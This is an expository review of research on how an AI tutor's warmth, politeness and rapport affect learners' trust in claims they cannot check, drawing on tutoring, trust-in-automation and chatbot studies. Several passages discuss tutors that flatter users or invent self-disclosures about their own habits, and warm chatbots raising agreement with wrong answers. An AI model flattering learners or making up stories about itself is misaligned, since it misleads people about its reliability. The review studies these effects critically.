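# How rapport with an AI tutor affects learners' trust in claims they cannot check

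## AI tutors and the claims a learner cannot check

An AI tutor is a conversational system that teaches one learner through dialogue. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They explain, ask questions, give hints and respond to mistakes, in text or by voice, and are usually friendly and patient. Learners have no way to check much of what they are told. Researchers have begun to ask whether the tutor's friendly manner, and weeks of contact with it, lead people to accept more of these claims than the tutor's accuracy justifies. They draw on older work about tutoring software, trust in machines such as autopilots, and how lay people choose which experts to believe, and since 2025 also on experiments with language models.

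A hypothetical first-year physics student has worked through mechanics problems with the same AI tutor most evenings for two months. It has always been patient with her, and the many answers she checked against her textbook were right. One evening she asks about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The tutor explains the idea and adds that, according to recent observations, dark energy may be growing weaker over time. Her textbook does not cover this, and she could not follow the statistics if she found the papers. How strongly she should believe the claim depends on how reliable the tutor is about recent research and how far physicists agree. She knows neither of these things, only that the tutor has been kind to her and right about mechanics.

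### How often current tutors err

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two different AI tutors. Goblins, a mathematics practice site, was provided to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona in the 2025–26 school year. Its tutor helps by text, by voice and by drawing on a virtual whiteboard, and pupils can talk to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Few pupils used Goblins for long each week. Half solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week or more. The other tutor is an assistant that the University of Maryland developed for its 40,000 students. In a trial, 15 of 30 professors added it to their classes, where it hurt engagement and grades. Undergraduates may use general chatbots more. *Understanding human-AI trust in education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) cites a survey in which 64.5% used one at least weekly.

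Many other educational chatbots are general-purpose models that a teacher has given a page of instructions. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 conversations that students and other users had with 35 such chatbots. When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models. They used a language model calibrated against human coding to judge the transcripts, and it found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. The conversations were short, with a median of seven messages. Only eight of the chatbots were designed mainly to help people learn; the rest answered questions or supported tasks.

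Much worse figures come from four classroom sessions in December 2025. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, gave 23 children aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor for Scratch, a language in which children program by stacking coloured blocks. The tutor was a version of Google's Gemini that received the child's screen as images. A turn is one stretch of speech by the tutor, and in 61.5% of the 603 turns in which there was an error to discuss, the tutor missed it. The share of distinct mistakes it missed was probably lower, though nobody has counted it, because a misplaced block that goes unmentioned for ten turns counts ten times, while a mistake that the tutor names at once, and the child then fixes, may count only once.

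Factual accuracy matters more here. Of 1,170 turns about the task, 17.0% contained a central factual error, and another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading through omission. Central factual errors also appeared in 15.3% of turns when one of the researchers tested a slightly earlier version in a quiet room with a studio microphone, so the noisy classroom and the children's very short answers don't fully account for them. Missed errors did fall sharply in that test, to 15.7%. These results call for some caution because the researcher who did most of the coding had also taught the classes, and because the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, dates from 2025.

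By contrast, in a 2025 trial in five British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) found five factual errors in 3,617 messages that a Google model drafted for mathematics pupils, or 0.1%. The task was narrow, because the model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and notes on the misconception behind it. A human tutor approved or changed every message before the pupil saw it. Tutors identified the five errors when they reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count would not include any errors they had missed. On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, described AI mathematics teaching as "fast and largely accurate", though less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

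These rates use different units (message, turn, conversation), and no single number describes all AI tutors, so they can only be compared roughly. If the physics student receives 30 messages an evening for 50 evenings, or 1,500 in total, she would see one or two factual errors at the British rate and about 250 at the Scratch rate.

### Four grades of checkability

Whether someone can check a claim depends on who that someone is. An unverifiable claim, as the term is used here, is one that a particular learner, with the knowledge, time and tools at hand, cannot check, whether or not an expert could. For the physics student, claims fall into four grades:

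1. *Checkable at once.* The tutor tells her that x = 3 solves 2x + 1 = 7. She puts 3 in place of x and sees that it does.
2. *Checkable with effort.* The tutor tells her that a pendulum takes the same time to swing whether the weight on it is light or heavy. With string, two weights and a stopwatch she can find out in half an hour.
3. *Checkable only by experts or a proof checker* (a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and rejects any step that does not follow). The tutor tells her that a new proof, 200 pages long, is sound.
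4. *Checkable by no one outside the source.* The tutor tells her that it worked through her problem twice before answering. The company that runs it might be able to look. She cannot, and neither can her professor.

The remark about dark energy belongs with the long proof because specialists can examine the observations and the analysis, and she cannot. This does not mean that specialists have settled the question. A claim's grade can also change with circumstances. She cannot in practice check a pendulum claim on the night before an exam, and she may be able to check the dark energy claim after six more years of physics.

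The learner could look the claim up. If she finds a paper that reports it, she has learned that some physicists believe it, which is useful, but she has not checked the claim. She now trusts the physicists instead of the tutor, which is probably an improvement. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, describe this as the usual solution for lay people, who cannot judge what is true in a specialised field and so decide whom to believe instead.

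Trusting claims one cannot check is normal and can be reasonable. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, point out that people take medicines and board aircraft without being able to verify either. But medicines and aircraft are backed by regulation, licensing and audit, and Jaidka and Cai see no comparable warrant for a chatbot's answer. The fluency and confidence that make the answer convincing come from the same system as the answer, so they add no independent evidence that it is right. A human lecturer's remark about dark energy falls somewhere in between. The student cannot check that either, but the lecturer has a degree, a reputation to protect and colleagues who would object to a mistake.

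Students go to a tutor because they do not know the subject, and the same lack of knowledge keeps them from judging its answers. Claims that learners cannot check are therefore a more pressing problem with tutors than with most other sources. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' own accounts, suggests that they catch obvious errors on familiar topics but miss subtle ones on unfamiliar topics.

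### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from engineering psychology. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A learner's goal is to gain true beliefs and some understanding, so her trust in a tutor is her expectation that what it says is true and meant to help.

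A learner relies on a claim when she writes it into her notes, repeats it to a friend or builds the next step of a problem on it. Lee and See distinguish this reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because other things also affect how people act, such as shortage of time or confidence in doing the task unaided. A student with an essay due at midnight may copy a claim that she half doubts. Another may trust the tutor entirely and still do the exercise alone because she wants the practice. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it, so anyone who infers trust from use alone will overestimate it.

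Calibration is the match between trust and what a system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities warrant, and distrust is less. Lee and See give an example of harm from each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost the potential benefits. The crew discovered their mistake when the ship ran aground, but a student who wrongly believes that dark energy is weakening may never encounter anything that corrects her.

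Some children in the Scratch classroom overtrusted their tutor. They had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong. Afterwards, nine of the 23 agreed that they trusted its answers to always be correct, eight chose the middle of the scale and six disagreed. The tutor had been fully correct in 63.8% of its turns. Scratch is also one of the easiest subjects to check, since a child can run the program and see whether it works. A single smiley-face question to 23 children is limited evidence, but if more than a third of them could overtrust a tutor in Scratch, the physics student seems no less at risk.

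Calibration on average is also not enough. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust follows the separate functions of a system instead of treating the system as one block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor is right 98% of the time on textbook mechanics and 80% of the time on recent research, and that nine in ten of the student's questions concern mechanics. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or about 96%. If she expects it to be right 96% of the time on everything, her trust matches its record almost perfectly. On recent research it is still 16 points too high. (Calibration has a second use, for the tutor's own statements: a well calibrated tutor that claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time.)

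Hendriks and colleagues identified, from earlier work on trust and credibility, three things people look for when deciding whom to believe: competence (or expertise), integrity (honesty and adherence to the standards of the field) and benevolence (good will towards others). They then tested whether readers distinguish the three. In their first study, 237 people read a blog post by a fictitious scientist about a drug meant to sharpen the mind. Their ratings of him on pairs of opposites, such as competent–incompetent, honest–dishonest and considerate–inconsiderate, fell into three groups.

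Ratings of integrity and benevolence were fairly closely correlated, at 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). Competence and benevolence correlated at only 0.37, and at 0.16 once the researchers held integrity constant. So readers who found the scientist considerate did not, for that reason alone, find him much more expert. If the same holds for tutors, a warm manner would increase trust mostly by making the tutor seem honest and well-meaning, and only slightly by making it seem knowledgeable. It may not hold, because these readers had read only a single page, whereas a learner might talk with a tutor for two months.

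Benevolence is also awkward to look for in software, which has no obvious intentions towards anyone. Lee and See replace it with purpose, meaning why the designers built the machine and whether someone is using it as they intended. By this standard, a student would judge a tutor's good will by what its maker wants from her, and a kind sentence on the screen is little evidence of that.

### The worry in five premises

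The worry about friendly tutors is an argument with several steps, and a person can accept some and reject others. It runs as follows:

1. Learners do not check much of what a tutor tells them, or cannot.
2. Warmth, meaning a friendly, caring and encouraging manner, makes them accept more of it.
3. The effect grows with contact, as rapport (a sense of mutual attention, ease and goodwill) builds up between learner and tutor.
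4. Trust that the tutor earns on material the learner can check carries over to material she cannot.
5. The trust that results exceeds the tutor's reliability.

The claim that people rarely check has the most direct support so far. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that those who saw an AI-written summary in their search results clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits. Students who expect an exam may be more careful than people searching the web. Jaidka and Cai also distinguish the ability to check from the motivation to do so. A link to a source may help a student who could check but hasn't bothered, but it does little for one who wouldn't understand the source.

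The intuition that a tutor's warmth leads learners to accept its claims has the least support in the evidence above. In the Scratch study, 17 of the 23 children agreed that the voice was friendly and patient, but nothing in the study connects that friendliness to their trust. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 undergraduates and found that "human-like" trust, the sort people place in one another, predicted their willingness to depend on a chatbot better than "system-like" trust in its functions and reliability. Their measure of human-like trust combines perceived ability with benevolence and integrity, so the result cannot show that kindness made the difference. If learners overtrust a curt tutor just as much, making tutors less friendly would make them less pleasant to use without reducing overtrust.

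Longer contact with a tutor could raise or lower a student's trust. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on something like faith. A student whose trust developed this way would examine new claims less and less. But a student who uses a tutor for two months also has two months to notice its mistakes, at least on mechanics.

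A learner who has found a tutor accurate on mechanics has some reason to trust it on cosmology, since a source that is right about pulleys is more likely to be right about dark energy than one that is wrong about pulleys. This inference is weaker when accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to accuracy on the other, and there is reason to expect this with language models. Their training text is full of explanations of textbook mechanics but may contain very little about a disputed result from last year.

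Whether rapport does harm then depends on whether learners trust the tutor more than its reliability warrants. If a tutor is nearly always right, a manner that makes a wary student listen helps her, and the first four premises could all be true without harm to anyone. The error rates above are of limited help in deciding this because they come from school mathematics, children's programming and chatbots that teachers set up for their own courses, and they include only errors that a teacher, a researcher or another language model could recognise. To measure the error rate for claims like the one about dark energy, specialists in each field would have to check the transcripts, and they would not always agree on what to mark as wrong for the newest results.

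## How tutors build rapport and what it does for learning

Developers were trying to give tutoring software the social skills of a good human tutor long before today's language models. Much of their work draws on *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, by the psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990). Rapport in this account exists only between people who are interacting and is not a personal trait. It has three components. Mutual attention means that each person takes a close interest in what the other says and does. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the feeling of being "in sync", when replies come at the right moment and neither person misreads the other.

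One component of rapport can be present without another. Teenage boys trading insults give each other attention but no warmth. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated because each knows how the other talks, but they are not being friendly.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the importance of each component changes as people get to know each other. Strangers expect some awkwardness and judge a first meeting largely by its friendliness. Later they care less about constant pleasantness and more about whether the conversation runs smoothly. Attention matters throughout. The two psychologists derived this from theories of how relationships develop and did not test it. If it holds for software, the physics student's rapport with her tutor would depend mostly on its friendly tone in the first week. By the eighth week it would depend more on whether the tutor gives hints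 when she wants them and responds correctly when she mentions "the usual trick". A tutor that kept no record of earlier sessions could stay just as friendly and still seem awkward to her.

A learner can feel rapport with a tutor that feels nothing. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal point out that people sometimes show interest and warmth they do not feel, and that the other person may still feel rapport. They thought coordination was harder to fake because it requires taking the other person's perspective. They also mention that writers since the early twentieth century have associated rapport with influence, such as suggestibility under hypnosis and patients' willingness to follow medical advice.

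### Five moves in conversation

Justine Cassell's ArticuLab at Carnegie Mellon University studied how pupils build rapport while they teach each other algebra. Some of the definitions below come from that work, which *Similarity in Observable Behaviors* (Sinha, 2016) brings together. The exchanges below are invented.

- *Self-disclosure* means telling the other person something about oneself, including one's failings. The student admits that she failed her last mechanics quiz. The tutor replies that it also gets minus signs wrong when it skips steps.
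- *Praise* can be general ("Perfect") or can name what was good. When she draws the forces on a sliding block, the tutor writes, "You remembered friction this time, and it points the right way."
- *Shared reference* calls up something the two have done together. She is stuck on a spinning skater, and the tutor tells her, "This is Tuesday's merry-go-round again, only with arms."
- *Teasing* breaks the rules of politeness in a friendly way. She gives the mass of a car as 12 grams. The tutor asks whether an ant will be driving, and she answers that it has clearly never seen her car.
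- *Patience with errors* keeps a mistake from becoming an embarrassment. She confuses mass and weight for the third time. The tutor doesn't bring up the other two occasions and asks her what would happen to each on the Moon.

Self-disclosure is an odd way for an AI tutor to build rapport. The tutor may well make sign errors, but the student cannot check what it says about its own habits, and any stories it tells about its schooldays are made up.

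ArticuLab used this research to build an animated classmate that takes turns with a pupil at teaching and being taught. ArticuLab's *RAPT* describes the system, whose name is short for Rapport-Aware Peer Tutor. The software classifies the pupil's latest remark, for example as praise or self-disclosure, with more than 80% accuracy. It estimates rapport from the conversation and from signs such as smiles and eye gaze, then chooses a social move to go with the next teaching step. To train it, the researchers recorded 22 pairs of pupils tutoring each other over two weekly sessions, and outside observers rated the rapport in each 30-second segment of video. The lab said an evaluation with American pupils in grades 6 to 8 was still running and gave no learning results. RAPT is therefore evidence that software could track and steer rapport before large language models arrived, but not that doing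 so helped pupils learn algebra.

### Polite tutors and test scores

Experiments on polite tutors come closer to testing whether a tutor's manner affects learning. They rely on a theory from linguistics that everyone wants to be approved of and not to be pushed around, two wishes it calls "face". A tutor who says "You did not save your factory. Save it now" threatens both, and can soften the threat by saying "How about if we save our factory now?" instead.

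In *The Politeness Effect*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used sentences like these to teach university students a program for modelling factories. A hidden experimenter chose what the tutor should convey, and software worded it either politely or directly. The 20 students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 on the final test, and the 17 with the direct tutor averaged 15.6. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording. But the result is fragile, because a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 25 if wording had no effect, and the researchers left out 14 of the 51 participants, some because they could do the task without help.

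Politeness made little difference to the scores of students who had an engineering background or rated their computer skills above average. Among the 28 students without an engineering background, the scores were 18.8 with the polite tutor and 14.1 with the other. These groups are small, but if politeness mainly helps beginners, it has the most effect on the learners who are least able to notice when a tutor is wrong.

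*The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* (Wang and Johnson, 2008) reports a later experiment with more mixed results. Adults recruited in Los Angeles spent two hours over two days learning Iraqi Arabic, and the analysis covers 50 of them. The direct tutor corrected a mistake with "No" and "Try again", while the polite one first mentioned that the question was usually hard. Overall quiz scores were 7.1 with the polite tutor and 6.6 with the direct one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions that learners had to answer aloud, the hardest type, the polite group scored 5.1 and the direct group 3.6. The direct group scored slightly higher on multiple choice, but that difference could also be due to chance. Learners' confidence in their ability to learn the language rose more than twice as much with the polite tutor as with the direct one.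 However, learners with the polite tutor did not feel more in control, which is a problem for the theory, because polite wording is supposed to protect that feeling.

The researchers also filmed these sessions, and in *Facial Expressions and Politeness Effect in Foreign Language Training System*, Wang, Johnson and Gratch (2010) used software to measure the learners' facial movements. From the first day to the second, learners smiled less at the polite tutor and more at the direct one. This fits the idea that friendliness matters less as people become familiar, although the cheek movement that marks a genuine smile did not show the same pattern. Alternatively, the polite phrases may have begun to waste learners' time.

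Wang and Johnson mention that Bruce McLaren tried polite wording in real classrooms but did not find the effect. *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) later compared laboratories with classrooms, and students who knew little of the subject with those who knew a lot. Wang and colleagues concluded from this line of work that a student's prior knowledge can change the effect of politeness. Polite wording may plausibly help some learners with hard material, but there is no good reason to expect it to help a whole class.

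### Stacy and the pupils who teased her

In *"Oh, dear Stacy!"*, Ogan, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) asked 12 pupils, roughly of secondary-school age, to think aloud while they taught a cartoon character called Stacy to solve linear equations in up to two sessions. Stacy learns from the pupil's examples and corrections, and explaining things to her is supposed to teach the pupil. The researchers sorted 3,433 remarks and compared each pupil's habits with their improvement from an algebra test before the teaching to one after it.

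Pupils who teased Stacy more, for example by telling her that she had got lucky or that a problem was solved "no thanks to you", tended to learn more. The share of teasing remarks accounted for about 65% of the variation in learning gains. Pupils who talked about her instead of to her ("she doesn't know fractions") gained less, and they tended to switch to the third person after they thought she had made a mistake. Compliments and encouragement were not significantly linked to gains. Among the eight pupils who worked with Stacy on both days, teasing rose from 2.4% to 5.0% of remarks while friendly remarks fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, which the researchers took as a sign of growing rapport.

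A correlation among 12 children can easily be a fluke or have another cause. Ogan and colleagues stress that their results are not causal, and suggest that pupils who feel confident about algebra may relax enough to tease. Children who teach Stacy also have to judge whether she is right, so jokes about her mistakes come naturally. With an AI tutor, the child is the one being taught. The Stacy study offers no evidence on whether a student who teases her tutor would be quicker to challenge it.

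### The same tutor under two names

Language models can now produce praise, jokes and patient hints in any quantity, but students may respond differently when they know that these come from a machine. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, reported an experiment that separated the tutor's behaviour from its identity. Each of 27 introductory computer science students had two text sessions of about half an hour, in which they explained in plain English what pieces of Python code did. They believed that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher wrote the replies in both sessions, following the same guidelines. Students were told that the "AI" replied slowly to give them time to think.

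| What students rated (maximum score) | Median for "human" tutor | Median for "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the tutor (24) | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |
| Support for their own choices (36) | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling of competence (12) | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |

The researchers made four comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125, and none met it. The interviews make the difference in connection more believable. Eleven students doubted that an AI could offer genuine care or connection. One objected to the supposed AI's "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing. But others found the same tutor's compliments encouraging, and five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One of them said of the AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." A student who is embarrassed to ask may find it easier to use a tutor she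 feels less connected to.

Vu and colleagues did not ask the students whether they had believed the labels, although several remarked that the "human" behaved like an AI and one suspected that it was one. If many had such doubts, the experiment would understate the effect of the label. The person who played the tutor also analysed the interviews, and knew during the first ten students' sessions which label was in use. Most importantly, the students spent only an hour with two unfamiliar tutors, which is a poor guide to how they would respond to one tutor over two months. A student who at first doubts that the program cares about her might stop wondering by week six, or might become more certain that it doesn't.

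The label could affect learning as well as liking. Ogan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people taught a virtual character from a script. Those who believed it represented a human in another room learned more than those who believed it was a program, although the character responded identically to everyone. Vu and colleagues did not test learning, so they cannot say whether their students would have shown the same difference.

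### Problems solved, explanations and distraction

The best evidence that rapport helps learning comes from human tutoring. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for designers of AI tutors, cites one study in which pairs of pupils with more rapport completed more problems. It cites another in which tutors with stronger rapport were better at getting students to explain their reasoning. The second result matters more for learners who have to judge a tutor's claims, because students who explain a step in their own words may notice that it does not follow.

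The evidence that rapport helps learners persist is weaker. Vanacore and colleagues link warm, supportive tutors to higher motivation, and four students in the human-or-AI experiment said that the "human" motivated them more. Neither result shows that software with a personality keeps pupils working. Few pupils used the practice site Goblins for long each week, even though it had avatars of their teachers.

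Socialising can also take time away from learning. Sinha analysed 12 pairs of pupils, half of them friends and half strangers, who tutored each other for an hour a week over five weeks. Pairs who matched each other less closely in the timing of their self-disclosures solved more algebra problems. Among friends, though, close matching went with a stronger sense of rapport, as reflected in higher ratings of attention and coordination. The correlations are modest (0.31 for problems solved) and come from a study that tested many possible relationships. Still, Sinha's explanation is simple and likely: the pupils had to fit both getting on with each other and doing mathematics into the same hour, so more time on one left less for the other.

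Human-like decoration may have a similar drawback. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with illustrations such as blood platelets drawn with arms and legs. Some human-like detail helped pupils remember and apply the material, but those who saw the most did no better than those who saw the least, perhaps because the extra detail took up attention. Reinecke and colleagues found little or no research on whether human likeness in chatbots affects learning. The comparison with a tutor is also loose because the illustrations couldn't answer questions.

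### Scores without a measure of belief

Sinha did find a sign that pupils influenced each other: in about 87% of the sessions, changes in rapport helped to predict when the two partners' rates of speech would become more alike. But speaking at a similar pace doesn't show that one pupil adopted the other's beliefs, and none of these experiments were designed to measure whether learners believed a tutor's false or uncheckable statements. Researchers wrote tests with known answers, and the tutors were meant to be right.

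With an accurate tutor, a credulous learner does well, so polite wording could raise scores either by making students pay closer attention or only by making them readier to accept whatever the tutor told them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to let the tutor make some false statements and count how many learners accepted them, as later experiments on warmth and error have done. The studies of rapport with software were also too short to show how familiarity affects belief, since none gave a learner more than two sessions with a program. Vanacore and colleagues still list the benefits and risks of sustained relationships with AI tutors as unknown.

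An accident in the experiment by Vu and colleagues comes close to the missing test. A student said a piece of code removed everything from a list except the text, when it did the opposite, and the supposed AI tutor confirmed this wrong description. The student discovered the mistake only when the tutor later showed model answers, and then excused the tutor on the grounds that AI "doesn't remember a lot". The physics student has no model answers against which to check the claim about dark energy.

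## Whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had a warm chatbot and a neutral one give people the same wrong answers, a comparison that the studies of polite tutors lacked. The participants were adults looking up facts rather than students with a tutor, but like students, they were asking about things they mostly did not know.

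### A cheerful chatbot that was wrong half the time

Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot on the same page. One question was which non-primates were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites credit Asian elephants. Another was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. The researchers picked questions that had conflicting sources or were easy to misread, because current chatbots got most of the easier ones right.

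The chatbot's answer to each question was on the screen from the start, with links to its sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and participants did not know this. They could click a button to open a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

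Agreement here means the participant chose the same option as the chatbot. The effects below are in log-odds, the unit of the researchers' statistical model, and the third column converts them to changes in odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone who would follow the neutral chatbot to a wrong answer half the time has odds of 1. If warmth doubled those odds, they would follow the warm chatbot two times in three.

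| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Visited an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
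| Visited another AI source | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.75 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row, the only one with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the effect on right answers is almost as large, so there is no good evidence that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. More likely, people agreed somewhat more with the warm chatbot whether its answer was right or wrong.

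The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from warmth raising the odds of accepting a wrong answer by less than a tenth to warmth nearly quadrupling them. With several outcomes tested, one p-value of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The analysis may also have hidden part of the effect. It controlled for how much participants trusted chatbots in general, but they reported this trust at the end, after six questions with a warm or neutral chatbot. If warmth makes people trust chatbots more, and that trust makes them agree, then controlling for trust removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

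Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers but did not detectably reduce the number of correct ones. One possible explanation is that each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The estimated effect on correct answers is also too imprecise to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

### Checking as a habit

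The researchers found no sign that warmth made people check less, but these estimates, too, are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, perhaps because participants took one page that agreed with the chatbot as confirmation. People who consulted other AI sources scored higher.

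Even if warmth doesn't stop people from checking, Yazan and colleagues suggest that it could make them more likely to believe the chatbot when its answer conflicts with what they found elsewhere. This is plausible but untested, since the extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided whom to believe. Four of them held it against the chatbot, and one complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

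Agreement with the chatbot was more strongly associated with participants' beliefs about what it could do than with its manner. After each question, participants rated how difficult it must have been for the chatbot. Those who thought it difficult were much less likely to agree, both when the chatbot was wrong (a coefficient of −1.87 for each standard deviation of the rating) and when it was right (−1.55). They avoided some errors but missed about as many right answers, and did slightly worse overall. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept wrong answers about it. A student who feels familiar with physics may likewise be more likely to accept wrong claims about dark energy from her tutor.

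This experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a very friendly one. Participants rated the neutral version's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm version's at 5.66. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a curt chatbot. It also can't separate warmth from flattery, because "Amazing question!" compliments the person who asked.

People can accept a chatbot's wrong answers even when it has not been made friendlier. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an AI assistant. They were right 67% of the time when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were also slightly more confident in their answers and asked fewer follow-up questions. Any effect of tone is likely to be modest compared with the 42-percentage-point difference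 in accuracy between good and bad advice.

### Why a human manner might raise trust

The usual explanation for an effect of warmth is that people bring their social habits to machines. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, trace this idea to the "Computers Are Social Actors" theory. According to the theory, people respond to a machine's social cues, such as a voice or a compliment, by the rules they use with one another, often without thinking about it. In early experiments, people thought better of a computer labelled as a teammate, preferred one that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to one with a male or female voice. On this view, the physics student might know that her tutor is software and still feel that doubting it would be rude.

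Critics have replied that some of the early results do not replicate reliably and that people now know computers much better. Some argue that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop as they come to understand it. If so, the effect might be weaker in students who have used chatbots for years.

Studies disagree on whether human likeness increases trust in a machine. Haresamudram and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found that human likeness had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other covered 108 samples and about 11,000 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect. But in the researchers' own experiment, people watched videos of either a humanoid robot or a plain speaker, with one of four voices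 that ranged in how human they sounded. The body and the voice both changed how human the device seemed, but neither significantly affected trust.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 more recent studies, five of them on human likeness. Most of the experiments among those five found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. For example, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not change how much people trusted it, and neither did human-like explanations.

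The kind of cue seems to matter. In one of the five studies, warmth increased trust more than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. A kind sentence might therefore increase trust more when it comes from a tutor with a name and a face than from a plain text box. "Human likeness" is too broad a category to be useful for studying tutors, since it includes both a robot's arms and an encouraging remark.

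How researchers measure trust may also explain some of the disagreement. Of the 33 studies, 24 relied entirely on participants' own reports of trust. Someone who has just enjoyed talking to a friendly agent may rate it highly on every questionnaire item, including trust, without being more willing to act on its advice. Yazan and colleagues measured what people chose, which is better evidence of reliance.

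### A tutor with a familiar face

Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment in which participants talked about game development with two AI agents. Both agents had the same knowledge, but one looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor the participants knew, while the other had a generic appearance. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable, though the announcement does not give the size of the differences.

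The participants knew Howard as an expert in the subject under discussion, so his reputation, rather than familiarity alone, may explain the result. An agent that resembled a friend with no knowledge of games would have been a better test of whether familiarity makes a source seem competent.

It may not matter much for a tutor which explanation is right. A pupil who trusts her teacher may extend that trust to the teacher's avatar on Goblins. But the teacher does not write or check what the avatar tells each pupil, so its resemblance to the teacher is not evidence that what it says is accurate.

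### Changing minds with facts and little rapport

The strongest evidence against an important role for rapport comes from research on conspiracy theories. Earlier work found that a conversation with an AI could make believers noticeably less sure. The AI was patient and respectful and also gave plenty of evidence, so either its manner or the evidence could have caused the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

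Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model and rated it again. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to the original kind of conversation or to a version with one feature changed. The main versions were these:

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
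|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Instructed the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Instructed the AI to be brief, which halved the length | 13.8 |
| Debate | Presented the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts | Instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

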